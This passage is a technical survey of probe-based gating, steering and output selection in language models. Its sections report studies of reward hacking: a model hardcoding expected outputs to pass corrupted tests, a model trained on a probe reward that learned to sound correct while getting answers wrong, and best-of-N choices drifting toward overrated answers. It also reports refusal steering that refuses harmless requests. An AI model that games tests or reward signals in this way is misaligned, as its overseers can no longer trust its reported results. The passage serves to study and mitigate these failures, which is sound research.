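Suppose a probe flags 95% of faulty answers and 5% of good ones. If its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.99. Among 10,000 answers, 1% of them faulty, it would flag 95 of the 100 faulty answers and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 16% of the flagged answers would be faulty. If 30% of the answers were faulty, that figure would be 89%. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it measures how often a randomly chosen faulty answer scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, which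 doesn't depend on how common faulty answers are.

Whether 16% is good enough depends on how often the intervention repairs faulty answers and how often it spoils good ones. Suppose steering repairs a third of faulty answers and spoils 2% of good ones. Steering every answer would repair 33 and spoil 198, while steering only the flagged answers would repair 32 and spoil 10, so using the probe would make a harmful intervention useful. But if steering spoiled 10% of good answers, steering only the flagged answers would spoil about 50, which is still more than the 32 it would repair.

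More generally, let p be the probability that an answer is faulty, b the average benefit of intervening on a faulty answer and c the average harm of intervening on a good one. Intervening pays if pb > (1 − p)c, or

p > c/(b + c)

In the example, this threshold is 6% when steering spoils 2% of good answers and 23% when it spoils 10%. A gate that triggers an extra fact-check can use a low threshold because a needless check does little harm, but a gate that triggers a refusal needs a higher one.

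The rule works only if the probe's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about a fifth of the answers it rates at 20% are faulty. If a probe is trained on equal numbers of faulty and good answers, its probabilities reflect a 50% fault rate. When it gives a probability of 95%, the odds are 19 to 1. If only one answer in 100 is faulty in use, engineers must multiply those odds by 1/99, which lowers the probability to 16%. This correction holds only if faulty and good answers look the same in use as in training, so engineers need some labelled examples from actual use.

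With such examples, they can also set a threshold without calibrated probabilities. *LEC* (2025) describes a method that accepts as many answers as possible while keeping the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen limit. The limit applies to accepted answers on average, so one kind of question can still have a much higher error rate than another.

### When the score arrives

A gate also has to act in time. A system that reads the probe's score at the end of the prompt can still change the whole answer, but one that reads it after the answer is finished can only withhold the answer, correct it or try again. However, the hidden state may by then contain evidence that did not exist earlier, such as a wrong step in the model's reasoning.

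In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu's probe for overthinking was 71.6% accurate at the end of the answer and 54.4% accurate at the end of the prompt. Always guessing the more common class gives 67% in the first case and 50% in the second, so the probe beat guessing by a similar margin in both, between 4 and 5 percentage points.

Late readings can still be useful. Another of Liu's probes predicted whether a finished answer was correct, which could help a system decide whether to withhold it. The probe's AUROC on a separate test set was only 0.610, but none of five measures of the model's uncertainty exceeded 0.569.

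Liu also compared the probe's confidence on each question with the effect of steering on that question, and found a correlation of −0.002. So the probe could not identify the answers that steering would fix. This fits with Liu's finding that matching the steering to the detected type of error brought no gain. A gate has to predict whether intervening will help, and a probe trained to detect faults doesn't necessarily do that.

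Engineers can check the probe's score repeatedly while the model writes, but then false alarms add up. If each sentence of a good answer has an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, a 100-sentence answer has a 63% chance of causing at least one. In practice, neighbouring sentences have similar scores, so the true figure would be lower.

Repeated checks also affect calibration. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) studies a rule that stops a model's reasoning when the estimated chance of a correct answer first falls below a threshold. The estimate is then close to the threshold, but the true chance may be quite different because the rule selects moments when the estimate is unusually low. The method therefore calibrates the scores separately for each threshold, using only the answers that the rule would have stopped.

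### Steering toward "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker tested a gate in their three models on 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions about films, books, people and places. The prompt allowed the models to reply "I don't know". Each model answered every question once by always taking the likeliest token, and five more times with random sampling. Sadeghi and Becker then sorted the wrong first answers into groups:

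- **Uncertain errors:** none of the six answers was correct, and at most two of the samples repeated the first answer.
- **Confident errors:** none of the six was correct, and at least four samples repeated the first answer.
- **Errors with a reachable answer:** at least one sample was correct.

They computed the mean activation difference between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one. They added this "unknown" direction from the end of the prompt onwards, at a strength that barely disturbed neutral text. The table shows the increase in the share of "I don't know" answers, in percentage points.

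| Group of questions | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Steering worked well on uncertain errors and hardly at all on confident ones. This is a serious limit because confident errors outnumbered uncertain ones in LLaMA (259 to 180) and Gemma (576 to 328). The random direction also affected uncertain errors more than confident ones, so part of the difference arises because uncertain answers are easier to change, whatever the steering direction.

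Steering rarely produced a correct answer, even when one was reachable. It corrected 11% of these errors in LLaMA and 3% in each of the other models, compared with 6% to 9% for a random direction. Each model had only 33 to 71 such questions, so these differences mean little. The results fit the earlier pattern that a fixed push can change whether a model answers but can't supply a missing fact. The effect on whether a model answers can be strong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence cut abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%.

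For the gate, Sadeghi and Becker trained a probe on the same labels and read it at the end of the prompt. Its AUROC was 0.915 to 0.945, but that overstates how well it could work as a gate, which has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones among the questions the model does answer. The model had declined to answer between 68% and 92% of the questions with no correct answer.

The gate steered a question if its score was higher than those of about 90% of correctly answered questions. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance that gating would pass if it kept at least 80% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors and lost at most half as many correct answers. They also tried a gate that needs no probe. It uses the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer,

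H = −Σ p log p

which is zero when the model is certain of the token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

The table converts their percentages into numbers of questions. Each cell gives the number of uncertain errors that became abstentions, then the number of correct answers lost. The last column shows the results of steering every question with a weaker push, set to lose as many correct answers as the probe gate did.

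| Model | No gate | Probe gate | Entropy gate | No gate, weaker push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 80 / 63 | 52 / 21 | 72 / 29 | 45 / 21 |
| Qwen | 37 / 14 | 31 / 4 | 28 / 6 | 15 / 4 |
| Gemma | 60 / 5 | 57 / 4 | 59 / 4 | 49 / 4 |

The probe gate passed only in Qwen, and the entropy gate passed only in LLaMA. The probe gate failed in LLaMA at all seven thresholds tried, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain the result. In Gemma, both gates kept nearly all the extra abstentions but lost four correct answers, more than half of the five lost without a gate. With numbers this small, the Gemma failure is weak evidence against the gates.

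The last column is more informative than the pass mark, which was somewhat arbitrary. For the same loss of correct answers, the probe gate prevented more of the uncertain errors than weaker steering without a gate did in all three models, and twice as many in Qwen. So gating does more than reduce the amount of steering. But the entropy gate did about as well overall and is much simpler.

The better gate for LLaMA depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with losing a correct one. Switching from the probe gate to the entropy gate prevents 20 more uncertain errors but loses eight more correct answers, which is worthwhile unless losing a correct answer is more than 2.5 times as bad as giving a wrong one. Removing the gate altogether prevents another eight errors but loses another 34 correct answers, so it makes sense only if a wrong answer is more than four times as bad as a lost correct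 one.

### A switch for refusals

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate "condition" vector to control when a refusal vector is added. The condition vector is the main axis of difference between the hidden states of 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. If the similarity between a prompt's hidden state and this vector falls on the chosen side of a threshold, the system adds the refusal vector for the rest of the answer. The layer, threshold and side were selected by a search for the best F1 score. In one model, the selected rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 was *below* 0.048.

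The method guarantees nothing about the score or the text, but Lee and colleagues measured refusals directly, on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The last column applies their results to 10,000 requests, 1% of them harmful.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Extra refusals per 10,000 requests (harmful / harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% | 45 / 218 |
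| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% | 33 / 79 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% | 64 / 139 |

These are good results, and steering without the condition made the models refuse harmless prompts too. But if harmful requests were this rare, most of the extra refusals would fall on harmless ones. The threshold was chosen using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so it isn't the best one when harmful requests are rare. The harmless test prompts also came from the same dataset as the harmless training prompts. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would probably trigger more false alarms.

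A gate can vary the strength of steering gradually instead of switching it on or off. *Dr. No* (2026), which steers visual question-answering models toward abstaining, scales the steering smoothly with the activity of features linked to abstention. It warns that steering without a gate can make a model refuse too often in general. Its scale is centred midway between the average readings for the two classes, a natural default that doesn't account for how common each class is or how harmful each kind of mistake is.

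### Pushes that depend on the score

Another family of methods uses the score to set both when to push and how hard. These methods apply the smallest push that brings the score within a limit.

Cheng and Amo Alonso, whose LiSeCo works this way, call a method "control" only if it enforces such a limit, and "steering" if it merely pushes in a promising direction. By this definition, LiSeCo controls the hidden states. Whether it also controls the text has to be measured, and they report that it changed toxicity, sentiment and language (English or Spanish) while preserving text quality. They suggest that if the hidden states stay within the limit but the text doesn't change as intended, the model may not be using the concept in the way the probe reads it. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of control theory in this field, credits LiSeCo with provable guarantees but concludes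 that true control with hard, verifiable constraints has largely not yet been achieved.

MERA, the method that Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, propose, connects the limit to the model's actual performance. Its probe estimates the model's error, defined as one minus the probability of the correct answer. When the estimate exceeds a threshold α, MERA pushes the hidden state until the estimate equals α. To choose α, it tries K candidate values on N labelled questions that the probe has not seen, and measures how much each one raises accuracy. It accepts a candidate only if the gain exceeds

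ε + √(ln(2K/δ) / 2N)

where ε is the smallest improvement worth having and δ is the acceptable risk of being wrong. The square root allows for luck, including the extra luck that comes from trying several candidates. If no candidate qualifies, MERA doesn't steer at all.

This gives a guarantee about the output, which is stronger than one about the score. If the calibration questions are independent and come from the same source as later ones, steering improves accuracy by more than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The improvement is an average, so steering can still make individual answers worse. With ten candidates, 1,000 questions, ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, the measured gain must exceed 6.2 percentage points, so MERA would reject an improvement like the 2.8 points from Liu's learned edit.

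Hedström and colleagues report that MERA reduced errors across several datasets and model families without making performance worse, and that it beat existing methods. However, MERA pushes along the probe's own direction, so if that direction steers badly, calibration can reveal the problem but not fix it. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found that, for the same reduction in toxic text, its own method preserved more of the models' general knowledge than MERA did. That comparison tried a range of values for α, so it tested MERA's push rather than its calibration.

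### Capping a direction linked to cheating

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, apply a one-sided limit to reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing the expected outputs into the code. From labelled reasoning, they computed a direction u of length 1 that separates passages heading toward a cheat from passages that reject one. At every token of the model's reasoning, they then replaced the hidden state h with

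h' = h − max(0, u·h − τ)u

Clipping caps the reading u·h at τ and leaves lower readings unchanged. It seemed promising because the highest reading in a stretch of reasoning predicted cheating better than the average did. The model also usually reasons about a cheat before it edits the code, which leaves time to intervene.

The cap guarantees only that the reading at one layer stays at or below τ. To assess the effect on output, Meek and colleagues measured how often the model cheated or submitted an honest attempt on the corrupted problems, and how often it solved the original versions. The table also includes plain addition, which pushes every reasoning token by the same amount.

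| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved original problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Push of 4 away from cheating | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Push of 6 away from cheating | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Push along a trained vector | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Rules against cheating in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

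Capping and pushing every token both clearly reduced cheating. Capping changes fewer hidden states, so in principle it should do less damage. The solve rates don't show this advantage, although each comes from 60 runs and has a 90% confidence interval of roughly nine points either way. The best result came from a vector trained to make honest statements more likely, added without a gate. Written rules also worked well, but Meek and colleagues found that a single contrary sentence in the user's message undid most of the rules' effect.

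The model tends to reject a cheat just before it gives up and submits, so pushing it away from cheating also pushes it somewhat toward finishing. This may explain some of the honest submissions. To check this, Meek and colleagues computed a direction for being close to the next action, and its cosine with u was −0.24. However, the model still solved about as many of the original problems, so it probably wasn't just giving up early.

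The directions still had some effect on everyday-language tasks, but the settings used for programming did not carry over. Hidden states were distributed differently along the directions in the everyday-language tasks, so Meek and colleagues set aside 91 of 400 examples to choose new settings. Pushing away from cheating then took a strength of 24, compared with 2 to 8 for programming, and reduced cheating only from 42% to 28%.

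## Do probes do better at choosing among outputs than at changing activations?

Once a gate opens, its success depends on how well the steering works. Guided decoding avoids steering. The model proposes several tokens, steps or answers, and the system uses a score to choose which to keep. Usually only the ranking of the candidates matters, which may be why probes trained on another model's text did well in Jao and Lampinen's audits. However, a system that keeps the highest-scoring candidate also tends to pick candidates whose scores are too high.

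### Reweighting the next token

Suppose an engineer wants a model to write positive reviews. For each candidate for the next token, a classifier estimates the chance that the finished review will be positive. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the token should have in a positive review:

P(token | text so far, positive) ∝ P(token | text so far) × P(positive | text so far + token)

The system multiplies the model's probability by the classifier's score, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. With three candidates, it works like this:

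| Token | Model's probability | Score | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

If the scores are right at every token, this gives the same result as letting the model write many reviews and keeping only the positive ones.

Now suppose the classifier gives the third token a score of 50%, when only 5% of the reviews that continue with it turn out positive. The right score would have cut the token's probability from 10% to 1.4%, but the wrong one raises it to 12%. If the same error can occur independently at 20 places in a review, the model will choose an overrated token at least once 93% of the time. With the right scores, it would choose one of those tokens 24% of the time.

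The classifier also has to score reviews that have barely begun, and a probe trained on finished reviews may give meaningless scores after three words. Scoring every candidate token would also take a lot of compute, because the model has to process each candidate before the probe can read its hidden state, so engineers usually score only the most likely tokens.

Three earlier methods show how the idea developed. *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), by Dathathri and colleagues (2020), steered the model using a small classifier on its hidden states. Before each token, it changed the model's stored activations in the direction that raised the classifier's score. FUDGE, by Yang and Klein (2021), multiplied probabilities as in the table, without changing activations. Its classifier learned from unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text would have the desired attribute. Controlled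 Decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues (2023), replaced the yes-or-no attribute with a predicted reward, which it could use to reweight tokens or to choose among longer blocks of text.

### Choosing whole answers or steps

In best-of-N, the model writes N complete answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Scoring with a probe adds little compute because the model has already computed the hidden states that the probe reads. *HSRM* (2026) describes a scorer that reads these hidden states at the end of each reasoning step instead of running another model over the text. Writing N answers still takes N times as much compute as writing one.

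Beam search chooses among partial answers while the model is still writing them. At each step the model writes K candidate continuations, and the system keeps the b with the highest scores. The model then writes K/b new continuations for each of these, and the process repeats until the answers are finished. With K = 16 and b = 4, for example, the system discards 12 of 16 partial answers at every step. This saves the computation needed to finish bad answers, but the system can't recover a good answer that it discarded early.

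### Why choosing disturbs a model less

Every candidate in best-of-N comes from the unsteered model. If the model writes a particular answer with probability p, that answer appears among N samples with probability at most Np, so best-of-N can make it at most N times as likely. With best-of-16, an answer the model gives once in a million tries comes up at most 16 times in a million. Steering has no built-in limit on how much more likely it can make an answer.

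A similar limit applies to the distribution of answers as a whole. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the KL divergence between the chosen answers and the model's ordinary ones is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. The true divergence can be much smaller, though researchers had long treated the formula as exact. If a model gives only two answers, equally often, the divergence can't exceed log 2 = 0.69 nats for any N, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases.

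This limit applies to a single choice between finished answers. If the system chooses the best of 16 after every block of text, the limits for the blocks add up, reaching about 37 nats after 20 blocks. But Beirami and colleagues report that choosing block by block generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with a tenth as many samples.

Choosing among outputs can't produce anything the model doesn't write. Galeone and colleagues' Gemma model always wrapped its JSON in code markers, so picking the best of 16 answers would not have removed them, whereas a small push to the activations removed them every time. Choosing worked better in Liu's *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, where the model often answered medical questions correctly, but not reliably. A majority vote among ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, while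 none of the 29 ways of steering helped. The vote didn't use a probe, but it shows how much choosing could help.

### When more candidates make the choice worse

A probe with a high AUROC can choose badly among many answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the probe ranks every right answer above every wrong one, except for one kind of wrong answer that makes up 1% of all answers and gets the highest scores. The probe's AUROC is 0.98, because a right answer outscores 98% of the wrong ones.

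Best-of-N then returns a right answer if the N samples include at least one right answer and none of the overrated kind. The probability of this is

0.99^N − 0.49^N

| N | 1 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50% | 90% | 93% | 85% | 53% | 0.6% |

The first extra samples mostly increase the chance that a right answer is available, while later ones mostly increase the chance that an overrated answer turns up. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly broad conditions, choosing more aggressively by an imperfect score either helps throughout, hurts throughout, or helps up to a single best point and then hurts.

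Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured such a rise and fall with up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B. They scored the answers with a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer. They also tested a remedy, which penalizes unusual answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's hidden states on typical answers, and its prediction error on a new answer indicates how unusual that answer is. The adjusted score is

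reward − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives accuracy on grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard).

| Benchmark | Reward, best N | Reward, N = 512 | Reward and penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
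| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, however, choosing the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's scores, so those scores seem to have been unreliable there. An accuracy of 1.7% is also lower than guessing would probably achieve on many of the BigBench-Hard tasks, perhaps because the highest-scoring texts often lacked a readable answer. Accuracy would probably have declined less with a better reward model, so these figures are a poor basis for predicting how any particular probe would perform.

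The same problem arises in robot control. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that larger values of N increasingly favour actions whose predicted scores are too optimistic. One remedy it tests is to pick candidates at random, favouring higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. This helped only modestly, and the best degree of randomness depended on the kind of error and on whether the goal was safety or finishing the task.

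### Errors add up during a search

Beam search uses scores at every step, so a scoring error at any step can harm the result. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), two 7-billion-parameter models solved mathematics problems with and without guidance from a model that scores reasoning steps. A problem counted as solved if any of the finished answers was right. With one answer per problem, guided search solved over 20 percentage points more of the GSM8K problems than unguided sampling. With 32 answers, guided search was about 5 points behind on GSM8K and nearly 30 behind on harder problems.

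To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang had the model finish each partial solution several times and counted it as viable if any attempt reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the model had produced viable partial solutions at some step and the search had discarded all of them. With a scorer that predicts the final outcome, the deficit on the hardest problems was 24 points when the scorer had been trained on problems of that difficulty and 33 points when it had not.

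These comparisons favour unguided sampling, because 32 varied answers are more likely to include a right one than 32 answers that descend from a few early choices. A user who needs one answer would still have to find it among the 32. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, instead compared the accuracy of a single final answer on MATH-500:

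| Model | N | No guidance, one answer | Best-of-N | Guided beam search | Beam search with variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 70.4% | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 70.4% | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 45.8% | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

By this measure, guided beam search was clearly worse than best-of-N in only one of four cases, by 14 problems out of 500. Both methods beat a single unguided answer in all four. The scorer was useful in both roles, but using it at every step added little or no benefit.

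Joo and Klabjan explain this with a model in which each score is the true value plus an error. At every step, the search must keep at least one partial solution that can still reach the right answer. Each hopeless partial solution adds another chance that a large positive error will rank it above the viable ones. A weak generator produces many hopeless candidates and few viable ones, so the same scoring errors are more likely to eliminate every viable candidate. If the search loses its last viable candidate with probability δ at each step, it still has one after T steps with probability (1 − δ)^T. With δ = 2% and 20 steps, it fails about a third of the time.

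Their remedy, in the last column, keeps partial solutions that have high scores but differ from one another. Similar solutions tend to share scoring errors, so a varied set is less likely to fail all at once. In a smaller test on 100 problems, adding random noise to the scores reduced accuracy by a relative 12.7% for ordinary beam search and 1.4% for the varied version.

Better scores would not solve every problem with beam search. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs examples where beam search misses the best answer unless the number of partial answers it keeps grows exponentially with the answer's length. This happens even when the scores are the same kind of exact values that make token reweighting work. Such a value averages over all the ways the model might continue, so a beginning that leads to one excellent answer and many bad ones can have a lower average than one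 that leads only to mediocre answers.

Scores for unfinished answers can still save computation if the system uses them only to drop unpromising attempts. Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, trained a reward model so that its hidden states partway through a good solution resemble those at the end of one. They compared each partial solution's hidden state with the average final state of good solutions. Dropping the unpromising partial solutions before a majority vote saved up to 55% of the generated tokens, with similar or better accuracy. But the training changed the reward model's hidden states, which goes further than fitting a probe to an existing model.

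### One probe as selector, steering direction and reward

The most direct comparison of a probe's uses comes from a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026). The project used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and a number puzzle called Countdown. The model has to combine three or four given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, it can make 62 from 97, 11 and 46 as 97 − 46 + 11. A simple program can check any answer.

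They first trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the checking program as the reward. They then fitted a logistic-regression probe to the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning, just before its answer. On held-out problems, the probe predicted whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.98.

The probe worked well as a selector. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy by 12.1 points, from 54.9% to 67.0%. Sampling until an answer scored above 0.95, with a limit of 16, reached 67.5% and took 6.3 answers on average. When the system gave only its highest-scoring answers, responding about half the time, 98% of them were right. In a version of the model with 1.5 billion parameters, choosing the best of 16 raised accuracy by 8.6 points.

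The overall AUROC overstates how well the probe chooses between answers to the same problem. It includes comparisons between answers to different problems, and the probe can get many of these right by recognizing that one problem is easier than the other. When Yeung and Ramaswamy computed the AUROC separately for each problem, the average was 0.93.

The project also did not compare the probe with a selector that uses only the visible text. In Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a selector based on surface features had matched the probe on one set of answers. On a second set, the probe chose correctly for 27 of 32 questions and the surface selector for 24, a difference too small to show whether the probe was better.

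The probe had no measurable effect as a steering direction. Yeung and Ramaswamy added it to the hidden state at the end of the reasoning and compared the result with adding a random vector of the same size. They repeated the experiment after training the model with the probe as its reward. The table gives accuracy in both experiments, with steering strength measured relative to the average length of the hidden state.

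| Strength | Original model, probe direction | Original model, random | After probe reward, probe direction | After probe reward, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7% | – | 23.7% | – |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 57.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

The first experiment used only 97 partly written answers, so the difference between two pushes has a standard error of about 7 points, and the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of 10 points. The push also came at a single token, after the model had finished its reasoning and perhaps already settled on an equation, whereas choosing among 16 answers could draw on 16 separate attempts at the reasoning. The project therefore shows that the probe helped choose among answers, but it only weakly tests how much steering could have achieved.

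Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude from the second experiment that reward training had turned the probe direction into a partial means of control, because steering along it at strength 1 gave accuracy 8.3 points higher than steering along the random direction. If the experiment again used 97 answers and the two groups were independent, that difference has a standard error of 5.8 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +20, so it is within sampling error. At strength 2, the random direction did better. Even at strength 1, accuracy with the probe direction was only 1.6 points higher than without steering, so most of the 8.3-point difference came from the random direction lowering accuracy.

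**As a reward**, the probe ruined the model. In each of two runs, Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced the checking program with the probe's estimated probability that the answer was right. The runs had different starting points:

| Starting model | Probe's score in training | Checker's score in training | First answer right, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already trained with the checker | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.32 | 55% → 24% |
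| Not yet trained with the checker | 0.47 → 0.99 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 29% → 7% |

The project's summary gives the losses as 25 and 22 points, but the 25-point figure comes from the training log. On held-out problems, the losses were 31 and 22 points.

The models had learned to write in the style of a correct solution. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven markers of this style, such as "step by step" and "therefore". Before the reward training, outputs with more markers were somewhat more likely to be right (a correlation of 0.32), so the probe could use the markers as evidence of correctness. In the second run, the share of outputs with at least three markers rose from 15% to 100%, and the correlation fell to 0.03. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the model began with an orderly analysis and then answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

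Best-of-16 used the same flawed score without such damage because it could only choose among ordinary outputs, in which style and correctness were still correlated. Training changed the outputs until that correlation disappeared.

Two milder designs kept the checking program in the reward. In the first, the reward was the checker's score multiplied by the probe's. The checker scored wrong answers at 0.1 or less, so the model could not earn a high reward by style alone. In the second, the checker still supplied the reward, but the model learned only from the four outputs in each group of eight that the probe rated highest. Accuracy on the first answer was 2.8 points higher with the first design and 1.5 points higher with the second than with the checker alone, but neither gain was statistically significant in a test that counted one output per problem.

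The second design also halved the average number of answers per output, from 1.83 to 0.91. An average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of outputs contained no answer, though Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the drop as learning to commit early and get the answer right.

They conclude that a probe is safer the less it contributes to the training signal. An equally good explanation is that the reward must depend at least partly on whether the answer is correct, since the design that failed was the only one they trained without the checker. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and cover only one small model, one puzzle and one training algorithm.

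### Rewards from probes that improved a model

A probe reward can work even without a checking program. Prasad and colleagues' system, which cut Gemma 3 12B's false claims by 58%, trained the model with rewards from probes that scored whether a retraction or correction had dealt with a false claim. They multiplied the probe's score by the original model's ratings of whether the text was legible and whether it was on topic, so a correction that scored well on the probe but read badly received little reward.

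They also looked for signs that the model had found an easier way to raise its reward. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not simply become more cautious. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by at most two points, and another model preferred its answers to the original's 50.9% of the time. The probes ranked corrections just as well on the trained model's hidden states as on the original's.

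The same probes were good at choosing among outputs. The success rate of the chosen corrections kept rising as the number of attempts to choose from grew to 256. At 256, choosing with the probes did nearly 15 points better than having Gemma rate its own attempts. Using the probes for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having a larger model check each correction with web searches.

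Reward training accounts for only part of the 58% reduction in false claims. The same monitoring, with corrections inserted as the model wrote, reduced the original model's false claims by roughly 31%. Prasad and colleagues also acknowledge that further training might lead the model to exploit the probes' errors.

Several differences could explain why this reward helped and the Stanford one did not. Prasad and colleagues' probes read a frozen copy of the original model, while the Stanford probe read a copy that the students kept updating to match the model in training. Only Prasad and colleagues combined the probe with other ratings, and their model had the narrower task of responding to a claim that another probe had flagged. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) proposes a similar safeguard, combining a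 penalty from a frozen probe-like critic with a comparison against reference answers.

A probe can also assist training without being part of the reward. Reinforcement learning often compares each output's reward with a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward on that problem, and adjusts the model according to the difference. A probe can provide this estimate. If the baseline doesn't depend on the output in question, a bad estimate makes training noisier but doesn't change which outputs it favours on average, so training doesn't reward the model for raising the probe's score. Yeung and Ramaswamy worked out such a design but didn't test it. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) develops the idea into a training method, using a linear probe that can be updated at every step with little compute.

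### Guidance from a deliberately weak probe

In flow-based language models, a probe improves the output by making useful errors. These models start from random noise and refine the whole text over many steps, rather than writing one token at a time. At each step, they predict the clean text and move toward that prediction.

Dilip, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Language Flow*, trained small networks to make the same prediction from the hidden states of an early layer. These probes don't classify texts or detect any attribute. They are simply worse versions of the model, and the method moves the text away from their predictions:

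guided prediction = s + (λ − 1)(s − w)

Here s is the full model's prediction, w is the probe's, and λ is the guidance strength. With λ = 1, the model runs as usual. If s = 0.8 and w = 0.5 for some coordinate, λ = 2 gives 1.1, which exaggerates the later layers' contribution. The method does not directly edit the hidden states at any step, but it changes the text the model receives at the next step, so it falls somewhere between choosing outputs and steering activations.

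In a model with 652 million parameters, guidance lowered perplexity from 38 to 23. Dilip and colleagues used perplexity to measure quality; it is lower when the text is more predictable to another language model, here GPT-2 Large. Repetitive text can also have low perplexity, so they compared outputs with the same variety of words. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, guidance raised accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 16.8 points, though they also changed how they scored the possible answers. The probes added only about 2% to the model's computation.

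Probes on early layers worked best, even though their own predictions were poor. A probe on a late layer predicts almost the same text as the full model, so s − w is close to zero and provides almost no guidance. The probe has to share the model's hidden states, because a separate one-layer model guided the full model much less effectively than a probe after the first layer.
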